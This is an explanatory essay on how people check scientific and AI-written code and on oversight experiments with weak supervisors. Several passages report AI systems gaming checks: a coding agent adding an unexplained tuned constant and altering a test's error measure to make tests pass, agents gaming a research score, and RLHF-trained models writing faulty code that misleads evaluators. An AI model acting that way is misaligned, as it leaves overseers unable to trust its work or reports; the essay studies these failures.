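A pseudo-oracle (a second, independent program) does not need a theorem, but it works well only if the two programs rarely make the same mistake.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities wrote the same program in Pascal and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program took radar readings and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further inputs and compared the results with those of another program they had good reason to trust.

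Of the 27 versions, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight versions failed.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one version. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles when the task called for comparing the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them differ in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Supporters of multi-version programming attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight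 & Leveson Experiment* that some of the attacks misdescribed what they had done.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Of the programs produced by 69 combinations of coding agent, language model and programming language, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more of those 48 programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

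The main shared fault was a geometric shortcut. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many versions instead used the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 8, the points fit, but the faulty program reports that they don't. This shows that different agents can settle on the same simpler calculation, though it isn't method substitution, because the specification didn't name a method.

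The published counts give a rough idea of how often a comparison would miss this kind of fault. Twenty-one versions failed at least once, and in 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these versions, both failed on exactly the same inputs. This is only possible if 16 of them share an identical set of failures. If a user compared one of those 16 with one of the other 47 versions, chosen at random, the second program would have the same failures about a third of the time (15 in 47).

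So a second program is useful but far from a guarantee. Ron and colleagues also let three programs vote, and average failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. More than two thirds of the possible trios had no failures. These results come from a single specification, and a harder or vaguer one could give quite different numbers.

A second program written under the same conditions may be a less independent check for method substitution than it looks. If one agent fell back on a simpler solver because a library was missing, another agent on the same computer will lack that library too. A program written on another computer with a deliberately different method is a better comparison. Even then, the outputs of two correct programs will differ slightly, and the user has to judge whether a gap of 0.0002 is numerical error or has another cause.

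### Checking an answer without repeating the work

Some answers are much cheaper to check than to compute. The product of two matrices, which are square grids of numbers, is a classic example. Suppose a program multiplies A by B, each with n rows and n columns, and returns C. Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2024), in *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory*, credit Freivalds with a fast check published in 1979:

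1. Make a list r of n random numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. If the two lists differ, C is wrong. If they match, accept C or repeat with a new r.

A correct C always passes, and Alexandrova and Lei (2013) prove in the lecture notes *CSE525* that a wrong one passes a single round with a probability of at most 1/2. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. The check passes only if D times r is zero in every row, including row i. If every other number in r is fixed, changing the j-th from 0 to 1 changes the total for row i, so at most one of these two equally likely values can make that total zero.

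Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 0), both sides of the check equal (19, 43), so it misses the error. It detects the error with r = (0, 1), because the two sides are then (22, 50) and (22, 51).

Since each round uses fresh random numbers, a wrong answer passes k rounds with probability at most 1/2ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for 20 rounds. Each round takes about 3n² multiplications, compared with n³ for ordinary matrix multiplication.

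| Size of matrix | Ordinary multiplication | 20 rounds of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1,000 | 1 billion | 60 million |
| 10,000 × 10,000 | 1 trillion | 6 billion |

Faster ways to multiply matrices reduce the check's advantage, but for large enough matrices the check still takes less computation than redoing the multiplication. The user should pick the random numbers in r after receiving C, because an agent that knew them in advance could produce a wrong matrix that passes.

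Scientific programs usually work with rounded decimals, so even a correct matrix product won't match exactly, and the user has to allow a small tolerance. In *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, Mascagni, Ji and Li (2017) adapt the algorithm for numerical work by drawing the random vector r from a bell curve. They report that this version has some chance of detecting every pattern of errors.

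Freivalds' check gives strong evidence that the answer is right but none about how the program got it. C would pass whether the agent used the ordinary method, a faster one or a table of stored results. Step-halving, by contrast, reveals the order of the method but only estimates the answer. Freivalds' check is enough for a user who just wants the product of two matrices. However, few scientific results can be checked so conclusively with so little computation, and simulated temperatures and estimated drug effects generally can't.

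### Different methods with the same outputs

If two methods give identical outputs on every input that a tester tries, no test on those outputs can tell them apart. The decay equation provides a simple case. Runge–Kutta methods come in many versions, and every standard fourth-order version that uses four slopes multiplies y by the same factor at each step of this equation:

1 − h + h²/2 − h³/6 + h⁴/24

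If the user asked for the classical version and the agent used the 3/8 rule instead, the results would match apart from rounding. To see a difference, the user would have to try another equation, such as y′ = −y².

Trying more inputs doesn't always help, because some methods agree on all of them. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which coding agents write programs and prove that they meet formal specifications. A computer checks each proof. These specifications cover every possible input, which no finite set of tests can do.

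One task involves assigning workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The 409-line reference program uses the Hungarian algorithm, which is efficient but intricate. Three of the four agent set-ups replaced this program with a 164-line one that tries every possible assignment and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. All three proved that their program met all 19 specifications. When they had to use the reference program, they could prove only 12, and the seven they couldn't prove included those requiring the answer to be optimal.

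The swap made the proofs easier because the specification requires, in effect, that no other assignment has a lower cost, and a program that checks every assignment follows that definition almost word for word. Ye and colleagues consider the replacement behaviourally correct but too slow for production. They had let the agents choose the implementation, so the swap doesn't count as method substitution. If a user had asked for the Hungarian algorithm by name and the agent hadn't mentioned the change, the same code would have been a substitution, and the same proofs would still have succeeded.

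With n workers and n jobs, there are n! possible assignments (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). Efficient versions of the Hungarian algorithm take a number of steps roughly proportional to n³.

| Workers and jobs | n³ | n! |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 3,628,800 |
| 20 | 8,000 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

At a billion assignments a second, the replacement would take about four milliseconds for 10 tasks and about 77 years for 20. A laboratory that assigns 5 instruments to 5 tasks has only 120 possibilities to try and would not notice the slowness, but one that tests the program on 10 tasks and then needs it for 20 would not get an answer in any practical amount of time.

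Running time can reveal the replacement even though the outputs can't. Going from 9 jobs to 10 multiplies the work by 10 if the program tries every assignment, but only by about 1.4 if the work grows as the cube of the number of jobs. As with step-halving, the tester has to know which ratio to expect.

Other swaps in the same benchmark were harmless. Two agents replaced a hand-written sorting routine with the one in the language's standard library, which many programmers would prefer. Whether a swap matters depends on what the user needs beyond the tested outputs, such as speed on larger problems, accuracy on different inputs or an error bound that holds only for the named method.

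### What tests of optimisation models provably miss

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, work out in detail which errors such tests can detect in one kind of program. They study language models that turn a written problem, such as how many vans and trucks to hire, into equations for a solver. Their tests are metamorphic relations backed by proofs. For example, raising the budget must not make the best plan worse, and in a problem that only involves costs, removing all demand must bring the cost to zero. Equations that break one of these rules are definitely wrong, provided that the tester has correctly identified what each number in the problem means.

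Li and Hai prove that some errors are invisible to such tests:

- Multiplying the whole objective by a positive constant changes no comparison between plans. This error is harmless, because the best plan stays the same.
- An extra constraint has no effect on the tests if it never limits the plan on any tested input. A stray rule that allows at most 1,000 trucks will go unnoticed until someone needs 1,001.
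- A single number in the wrong units passes every test that varies one number at a time. If the model treats a van's cost of $10 as $100, raising the cost still makes the plan more expensive or leaves it unchanged, just as it should.

A test can reveal the units error when two items play the same role in the problem. If vans and trucks differ only in their numbers, swapping all those numbers should leave the total cost unchanged. The mistaken factor of ten still applies to the van after the swap, so the total will usually change.

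To test the theory, Li and Hai planted errors in 326 correct models. As predicted, the tests caught none of the 326 rescaled objectives and none of the 326 redundant constraints. They caught 38.8% of the units errors, almost all through swaps. They caught every reversed objective, such as maximising cost when the problem called for minimising it.

They also caught 40.4% of the 1,321 planted errors that left the best value unchanged, which would have gone undetected even with a complete answer key.

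One simple rule is to change a number drastically and flag the model if the result changes by less than a set cut-off. Li and Hai prove that no cut-off makes this rule both useful and free of false alarms. For example, if a warehouse has room for a million boxes and demand is for a hundred, a correct model will give the same result when the capacity falls to a thousand. In their experiment, the rule with a cut-off of 5% rejected 54.9% of the correct models, while the proved tests rejected none.

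That zero depends on reading the problem correctly. When a language model had to work out what each number meant, the tests flagged 155 of 562 generated models whose answers were right. Some of the flagged models had real defects, but about three quarters of the flags came from misreadings, such as treating a cost per trip as a limit.

Missing constraints were the hardest errors to catch without a reference. Given a correct list of the problem's constraints, the tests caught 42.9% of the models that were missing one. When the tests could use only the generated model's own constraints, they caught none, because nothing in the model indicated that a constraint was missing.

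## How well do scientists judge results they cannot look up?

Oil companies search for oil by sending sound waves into the ground and recording the echoes from layers of rock. The recordings usually contain at least as much noise as signal, so software cleans them in about 30 steps before a geoscientist sees a picture of the rock. For *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?* (1994), Hatton and Roberts ran the same recordings through nine commercial packages, which rival companies had written independently in Fortran. For 14 of the steps, the companies had worked from published mathematics that left little room for interpretation. A 46-page document fixed the order of the steps and every adjustable setting.

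The packages should have agreed to about six significant figures. In *The T-Experiments*, Hatton (1997) reports the average difference between them at successive points, relative to the size of the signal.

| Point in the processing | Approximate spread between packages |
|---|---|
| After reading the data from tape | 0.001% |
| Fourth comparison point | 8% |
| Sixth to tenth comparison points | 30–100% |
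| After a step that compresses the data | 20% |
| When the geoscientist inspects the picture | 100% |

On average, the disagreement grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code, according to the 1994 abstract reprinted in Wilson's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021). Different computers can't explain much of this, because a single package's results had agreed to about four figures across different machines. Hatton and Roberts reported some of the discrepancies to the developers, who found a fault each time and removed the discrepancy by correcting it. These faults had been in the packages for some time, although every company had a quality system and a written testing policy.

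With a spread of about 5%, the final pictures looked clearly different. Hatton and Roberts showed them to experienced geoscientists from companies outside the study, who still regarded them as equally legitimate views of the rock. The choice between them could decide where a company drilled a $20 million well. In normal work a geoscientist would see only one of these pictures and have little reason to doubt it.

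The experiment shows that people who knew the subject well could not use that knowledge to rule out faulty output, but it doesn't give a miss rate because nobody knew which picture was closest to the truth. A majority vote among the packages might not have helped much either, because the disagreements were not random. The results clustered in groups, and different packages were furthest from the rest at different steps.

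Twenty-five years later, a comparison of programs that map the seafloor from sonar echoes found a similar problem. According to Wilson's summary, maps made from the same data often differed by more than 5 decibels, a factor of about three in intensity. Some differences came from how the programs did the calculations, and others from the scientific assumptions built into them.

### A fault in a published chemistry script

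An error can also be too small to notice by eye. In 2014, the chemists Willoughby, Jansma and Hoye published scripts that help calculate chemical shifts, the positions of a molecule's signals in nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). Chemists compare calculated shifts with measured ones to decide which of several possible structures a molecule has.

A molecule in solution switches between several shapes, and its measured shift is an average over them. Shapes with lower energy are more common, so they get more weight in the average. The script therefore has to match each shape's energy with its shift, which are in separate files. Chemistry World explains that the matching failed on operating systems that don't sort files by name. The script then gave one shape's weight to another.

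Suppose a molecule has two shapes with shifts of 170 and 180, and 90% of the molecules have the first shape. The correct average is 171. If the script swaps the weights, it gives 179. Any weighted average of the two shifts lies between 170 and 180, so the wrong result is still chemically plausible.

The real error was smaller in the case that exposed it. Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts* reports that one calculation gave the correct result, 173.2, on Windows 10 and an older version of macOS, but 172.7 on a newer version of macOS and 172.4 on Ubuntu Linux.

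Graduate student Yuheng Luo found the discrepancy while checking another group's results just before publication, according to the University of Hawaiʻi's *UH team finds NMR computation glitch* (2019). Luo's adviser, Rui Sun, said the results should depend only on the chemistry. Changing the operating system should therefore leave the output unchanged, which software testers call a metamorphic relation. Luo could see that something was wrong without knowing the correct shift or judging whether 172.4 was reasonable.

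When *Characterization of Leptazolines A-D* (Neupane, Neupane and colleagues, 2019) reported the fault, other papers had cited the script more than 150 times. Some of those papers probably didn't use it, and others may have used it on an operating system where it worked. Most researchers had not recorded their operating system, so readers could not easily tell which results were affected.

### How researchers check AI-written code

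*How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (O'Brien, 2025) draws on a 2024 survey of 199 researchers at one US university who used language models to write code, interviews with 14 users, and logs of their work with the models. Many were using a programming language or library that they knew only slightly. Their most common check was to run the code and look at the output. Some asked the model to explain the code and accepted the explanation without consulting anything else.

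The participants were generally confident that they could catch errors, but the logs contained several cases where a model had introduced unintended behaviour that could affect the science. O'Brien also describes earlier observational studies. In one, a user accepted a table of summary statistics because it had the right shape, although the numbers were wrong. In another, professional analysts successfully used similar quick checks. A third study, of 24 less experienced programmers, recorded eight cases where someone accepted generated code without checking it.

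The most detailed figures come from O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty's *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026). In the summer of 2025, they asked researchers to describe one recent task they had used AI for and how they had decided the output was acceptable. The team could classify 506 of the answers.

| Reported check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output (other than plots) | 22.5% |
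| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Inspected a plot or other visual output | 16.2% |
| Used domain knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation, published work or reference code | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with a known or earlier result | 7.5% |
| Asked the AI to explain | 2.8% |
| Ran a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague to review it | 2.0% |
| Checked the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |
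| Compared with another AI | 0.4% |

Many people reported more than one check. Some probably left out checks they had done, and the researchers counted only those an answer explicitly mentioned. The 2.8% figure also describes single tasks rather than general habits. Of the same respondents, 28.7% said they regularly used unit tests (small automated tests of individual parts of a program).

Of the four most common checks, only reading the code would have much chance of revealing that the cooling rod simulation uses backward Euler, and only if the reader recognised the method.

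People who used AI for mathematical or scientific computing, the category closest to the rod, were somewhat more careful. Of these 59 accounts, 34 described more than one check and only seven relied on running the code alone. Some respondents compared results with textbook examples or hand calculations. Another wrote a set of tests for a function containing "heavy math that I didn't fully understand, and didn't need to fully understand". Such tests can be reasonable, but they can't distinguish between methods that give the same answers.

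O'Brien and colleagues also asked respondents how confident they were in their ability to evaluate the output. This confidence had almost no correlation with the number of checks they reported (0.05). It correlated more strongly with their confidence in the AI tool (0.33) and in their own ability to do the task without it (0.30). Trust in the tool may partly replace checking, or short written answers may be too crude a record of what people did, but the survey data are not enough to determine which. Years of programming experience didn't predict which checks people reported, or how many.

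These habits may already have changed. ChatGPT was the main tool for 61.7% of respondents, and only seven people named Claude Code. Coding agents can run code and write their own tests, which gives users more evidence but also far more code to check.

None of these studies measured how often researchers catch a fault. To do that, a study would have to give scientists a mix of sound AI-written code and code with known faults, then count the misses and false alarms. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) reports that its developers knew of no established benchmark for how well checks catch defects in AI-written scientific code, and that they built one to test AI reviewers. Eight models caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 planted defects that reached them, and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 sound pieces of code.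 Comparable figures for human scientists appear to be unknown.

Peer review offers some indirect evidence. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One of these papers reported 1,000 random iterations of a validation procedure, but an AI reviewer read the code and found that it ran 68 fixed splits of the data, one for each brain region. A reader of the paper would have been wrong about the method in much the same way as a user whose agent had substituted a different method.

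*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) reports faults that AI reviewers raised and human reviewers did not. In one case, a program meant to measure how well a model fitted real data had run on simulated data, which made the reported fit meaningless. But the human reviewers may never have opened the code, so we can't conclude that they would have missed the fault if they had looked.

### A constant with no meaning

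*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes in unusual detail how a scientist supervised a coding agent. Over 12 working days and 57 sessions, Claude Code wrote CLAX-PT, a program of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster. Nguyen had an established program, CLASS-PT, as a reference, and the agent had to match nine of its outputs to within about 1%.

Nguyen documented 15 issues and reports that the agent resolved ten of them alone. In these cases, a test showed a clear discrepancy, and the agent compared intermediate numbers with the reference until it found the cause. One cause was a matrix stored by rows when the reference stored it by columns. Nguyen sped up two more repairs by noticing that numbers were the wrong size. The other three needed Nguyen's knowledge of the physics.

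The count of ten is slightly high. The appendix marks 11 events as autonomous, but in one of these the agent introduced a faulty constant, and in another it changed how a test measured error without changing the program. That leaves nine or ten real fixes, which is still most of the list.

The longest delay came from a design choice. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie a certain distance apart. The motions of matter blur this pattern, and in astronomers' maps the blurring depends on direction, because a galaxy's motion towards or away from Earth changes its apparent distance. CLASS-PT has two versions of the calculation, a simple one that blurs the pattern equally in all directions and a more complex one that varies the blurring with direction. The agent had found both and chosen the simple one, which was reasonable at the time, but that version could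 not reproduce the six outputs that depend on direction.

For 33 sessions, the agent adjusted coefficients within this design. Errors ranged from 8% to 86%, and each change improved one output but worsened another. Without mentioning any physics, Nguyen asked the agent to consider whether the design itself was wrong, but it defended the design and carried on. Nguyen then explained that the blurring depends on direction and proposed calculating the pattern at a series of angles and combining the results. The agent rebuilt the calculation in one session, and the errors fell to 1–2%.

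Two outputs still failed. To fix them, the agent added a constant, α, that scaled one term in the formula for the blurred pattern. It tried values from 0 to 1 and found that α = 0.27 brought all nine outputs within 1% of the reference. The agent saved this version, and the code passed every test.

One of the two checks that exposed the constant was to set α to 0, which pushed the errors in some of the simpler outputs above 1%. Nguyen took this as a sign that α was compensating for a fault elsewhere. This test alone is weak evidence, because removing a genuine physical term would also increase the errors.

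The other check was more decisive. Nguyen asked what α stood for in the theory, or whether the agent had copied it from CLASS-PT. The agent confirmed that it had no derivation for α and that α appeared nowhere in the reference. Nguyen then pointed out that one part of the formula still blurred the pattern equally in all directions. Correcting that took three lines of code, and all nine outputs passed without a tuned constant, 50 minutes after the agent had introduced α.

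From the start, the project had a written rule that Nguyen would reject "fudge factors", meaning any correction tuned to make a test pass. The agent didn't report α as a violation, because it treated α as a free parameter in an existing physics formula. The calculation does contain legitimate free parameters, some fitted to data, but each stands for a specific physical effect. To apply the rule, the agent had to tell these apart from a number that merely improved the match, and it didn't do so until Nguyen asked.

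Another rule called for tests at several values of the cosmological parameters, such as the amount of matter in the universe. Nguyen argues that α would have given wrong predictions for any values other than those used to choose it. But Nguyen also says these tests were active from the beginning and did not catch α. Nguyen doesn't fully reconcile the two statements, so it is unclear how well a wider range of tests would have worked.

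Whenever an agent adds a constant, the user could ask, as with α, what it represents and where it appears in the reference. A person with little knowledge of cosmology could ask this too, but would have more trouble recognising a plausible false answer. The agent answered truthfully about α.

This is one project with one supervisor, who is also the author. The session transcripts no longer exist and the development log doesn't record who proposed each fix, so the division of credit rests partly on Nguyen's memory. Nguyen stepped in mainly when the agent was stuck, so there were few chances to see Nguyen be wrong and the agent right. Nguyen concludes that how the agent was supervised mattered more than the model's ability, but without a comparison with another supervisor or model, this can't be much more than an opinion about the project. The work dates from April 2026, and newer models may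 behave differently.

The reference implementation, CLASS-PT, revealed the remaining 1–2% error, but it also gave the agent a target to which it could tune α. Without it, the agent would have had no reason to invent the constant, but Nguyen would have had no failing test either, and the program might have kept the wrong formula for blurring.

### Where people put their effort

In seven of the eight projects collected by Li and colleagues, people concentrated on validation because they could not rely on the agents' own reports of success. They chose representative data, set the standards that results had to meet, investigated discrepancies and decided whether the evidence supported each claim. In the eighth, HI.SIM, people did almost nothing after the first prompt.

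Contributors to the other seven also had to keep improving their checks, because real data exposed problems that small simulated datasets had missed. Programs needed more validation when agents changed more of the code. These are the contributors' own accounts, and Li and colleagues did not reproduce every result. But the contributors had volunteered successful projects and were mostly enthusiastic about agents, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate this difficulty.

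Barnes (2026), an astronomer, writes in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* that an agent can produce thousands of working lines of code in minutes, while a person may need days or weeks to become convinced that they are correct. Even a careful check can go out of date. In one of Barnes's examples, a researcher verifies a data file from the second step of an analysis, and an agent later changes the script that produced it. The result in step eight is then still based on the old file, and the researcher doesn't know.

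### Three kinds of knowledge

The word "expert" hides an important difference between these cases. Judging a scientific program can require knowledge of:

- **the subject**, such as how heat flows or which terms belong in a theory of galaxy clustering
- **numerical methods**, meaning how a calculation approximates the answer and how its error should behave
- **code**, meaning what a particular program in a particular language actually does.

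In *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science*, Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish between knowing the field, framing a problem so that a program can solve it, and writing the code. They warn that people can't effectively review what they don't understand, and advise learning at least one programming language before relying on AI.

Expertise in one area doesn't guarantee expertise in another. The geoscientists understood rocks but could not see an indexing error in a finished picture. Knowing that chemical shifts don't depend on the operating system was enough to recognise a fault in the chemistry script, but finding its cause required knowing how Python lists files. Many of O'Brien's interviewees knew what analysis they wanted but didn't know the programming language well enough to write it.

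A physicist who knows how heat flows will see the rod's temperature fall smoothly and find nothing wrong with the backward Euler result. A numerical analyst who knows little about metal can still detect backward Euler by halving the time step. A programmer can describe exactly what each line does, but won't realise that Crank–Nicolson is missing without knowing what it looks like.

Knowledge of the subject may help little when an agent replaces one numerical scheme with another, but it is more useful when the agent changes the scientific model itself. Nguyen could object to α because every term in the formula was supposed to have a physical meaning. In the bayesm case, a statistician who knew why HART adapts its shrinkage to each coefficient could object to a fixed constant, if someone pointed it out.

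The number of scientists who lack each kind of knowledge is hard to estimate. O'Brien cites estimates that around half of scientists who program have had no formal training in it. A 2014 survey of researchers at UK universities, which O'Brien and colleagues cite, found that about a fifth of those who wrote their own software had no such training. Neither figure covers numerical methods, and people can learn a great deal without a course.

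Knowledge also helps only if people use it. One respondent to the 2025 survey admitted that as the code got longer and more complicated, they read less of it and relied more on running it to see what happened.

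## What have experiments with weak supervisors found?

Oversight researchers have run many experiments in which a person or a weak model judges AI answers without seeing the answer key, although it may not be known how often scientists miss errors when they check AI-written code.

### People who could question a model

The multiple-choice questions in Bowman and colleagues' experiment tested either knowledge of specialist facts or understanding of a long story. People who talked to a chatbot got more questions right than either unaided people or the chatbot alone.

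This suggested that people can catch a model's errors by questioning it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses the conversations and offers a less encouraging explanation for the results on factual questions. People may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and copied the chatbot when they didn't.

Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 four-option questions, and a chatbot is right 70% of the time on any subset of them. The person would score about 47 by guessing on the other 70, and the chatbot alone would score 70. A person who answers the familiar 30 and copies the chatbot on the rest would score 79 without judging the chatbot's reasoning. This strategy no longer beats the chatbot alone once the chatbot knows everything the person knows.

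The lengths of the conversations fit this explanation. In the original data, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the right answer and 5.6 when they got the wrong one. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. But harder questions could cause both longer conversations and more mistakes. On the story questions, conversation length made no clear difference, so people's success there needs another explanation.

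### Strong models trained by weak ones

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small model. The small model can't do the task well, and a much larger one has to learn from its error-filled answers. The researchers keep the correct answers and use them to measure three things:

1. They train the small model on correct answers and record its accuracy. This is the weak performance.
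2. The small model labels new examples, and the researchers train the large model on those labels. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. They train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The "performance gap recovered" is then:

(weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the three accuracies are 60%, 75% and 90%, the large model has recovered 15 of a possible 30 points, for a score of 0.5. A score of 0 means it did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means the teacher's errors did not lower its accuracy.

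Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, and typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. This rose to nearly 80% when they also rewarded GPT-4 for being confident in its own predictions. Recovery was much poorer when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer. The method probably works because the large model already has most of the relevant knowledge, and the labels only need to indicate which task to apply it to.

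Calculating the measure's ceiling requires correct answers, so nobody can use the measure on a task whose answers are unknown. It also doesn't show what share of errors a supervisor misses, because the small model never reviews the large model's work.

Researchers still use the same three steps and formula, as in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025). Later work has also confirmed that the teacher's quality matters. In image classification, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the share of the gap recovered fell steadily as the teacher dropped further behind the student. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically and adds that a student trained too long on weak labels starts to learn their errors.

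In 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported a much higher score, achieved by AI agents. Two human researchers first spent seven days on the problem, using two small Qwen models as teacher and student, and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents then worked on it for five more days and reached 0.97. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the agents were nine instances of Claude Opus 4.6 with access to a server that scored their attempts.

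Anthropic reports that the agents also gamed the score in ways it had not anticipated, and The Decoder reported in its headline that the results "vanished in production". The 0.97 is therefore good evidence that agents can search effectively when they are given their score, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a supervisor has no correct answers to score against.

### Training on human approval

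Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the second model rates highly.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to spot. In the programming part, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether an AI-written program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests, but they couldn't see the full set of tests used to determine whether it was correct, which averaged 34 per problem. In the reading part, 35 people had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage. Other people had already established the correct answers with no time limit.

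After the training, the evaluators' miss rate for programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. On the reading task, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one source of ratings and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The models' accuracy barely improved. The evaluators spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540), so they weren't being lazy.

Wen and colleagues trained the programming model with a stand-in for human approval, rewarding it whenever its program passed the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The model learned to write faulty programs that passed simple tests, including new ones the evaluators wrote later. Its programs also became harder to read. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier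 model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easier to find.

Some of these results are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading model was given only the first 482 tokens (words or pieces of words) of passages that averaged about 5,000. The model that rated its answers was not given the passages at all. The reading model therefore usually lacked the information needed to answer, and in repeat runs it chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

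Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full text, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. This time, accuracy rose during training. They tested only one of the two sources of ratings and did not repeat the human evaluation. The original researchers replied that such cuts are common in practice, and that they had withheld the passages from the rating model to imitate people with no time to read them. But most developers would probably want their model to read the text, so the reading results are a poor guide to what this kind of training normally does.

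The programming result has held up better. The same software cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the effect. The study is still small, with only ten evaluators. Error rates rose for nine of them (p = 0.049).

### Missing information and missing skill

A supervisor may lack information, skill or both. A judge who has to answer a question about a story they haven't read lacks information, and can answer once someone shows them the right paragraph. A judge who has a logic puzzle and a proposed solution but can't tell whether the solution works lacks skill. They already have all the material, although someone could still help by pointing out the step that fails.

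Debate might help with either problem. In its usual form, it works like this:

1. Two AI debaters take opposite answers to a question.
2. Each argues for its answer and responds to the other, often over several rounds.
3. The judge reads the arguments and chooses an answer.

The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend when an opponent can expose its weak point.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. In the original version, the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees is right 50% of the time. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for, so if it chooses correctly 75% of the time, a judge who always agrees is also right 75% of the time. Open consultancy is therefore a harder baseline for debate to beat, and closer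 to how people normally use AI.

Earlier debate experiments gave conflicting results, which Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) review in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. When the judge couldn't see the passage that a question was about, debate beat consultancy, partly because the debaters brought up evidence from it. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage. The gains were smaller in a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, in which weak models judged work in mathematics, coding and logic. Differences in what the judges could see may explain part of the conflict, but the studies also used different tasks, judges and rules.

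### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues tested debate with a judge that lacked skill but not information. A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic then stated whether it agreed and why, and both sides argued their case. The judge, a weaker model, read everything, including the problem and the solution, and decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers checked the judge's decisions against test cases for the programs and known answers for the puzzles. They compared debate with open consultancy, which was the same process without the critic.

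The judges were scored by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for wrong solutions and one for correct solutions. The first combines the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects with the share of its rejections that are justified. The second is the same calculation for correct solutions and acceptances. A judge that accepts everything gets a poor macro-F1, even if most solutions are correct.

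| Strong model and judge | Task | Solved alone by strong model / judge | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% / 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% / 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 |

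The last two differences could easily be due to chance. In the other three pairs, the critic reduced the judge's miss rate by 7 to 10 points and left the false-alarm rate about the same. The size of the gain depended partly on how the judge's instructions were worded. With simpler instructions, the first pair gained only 7.3 points.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further argument made no measurable difference. On programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't close the gap in the first pair, so extra computing alone doesn't explain the benefit.

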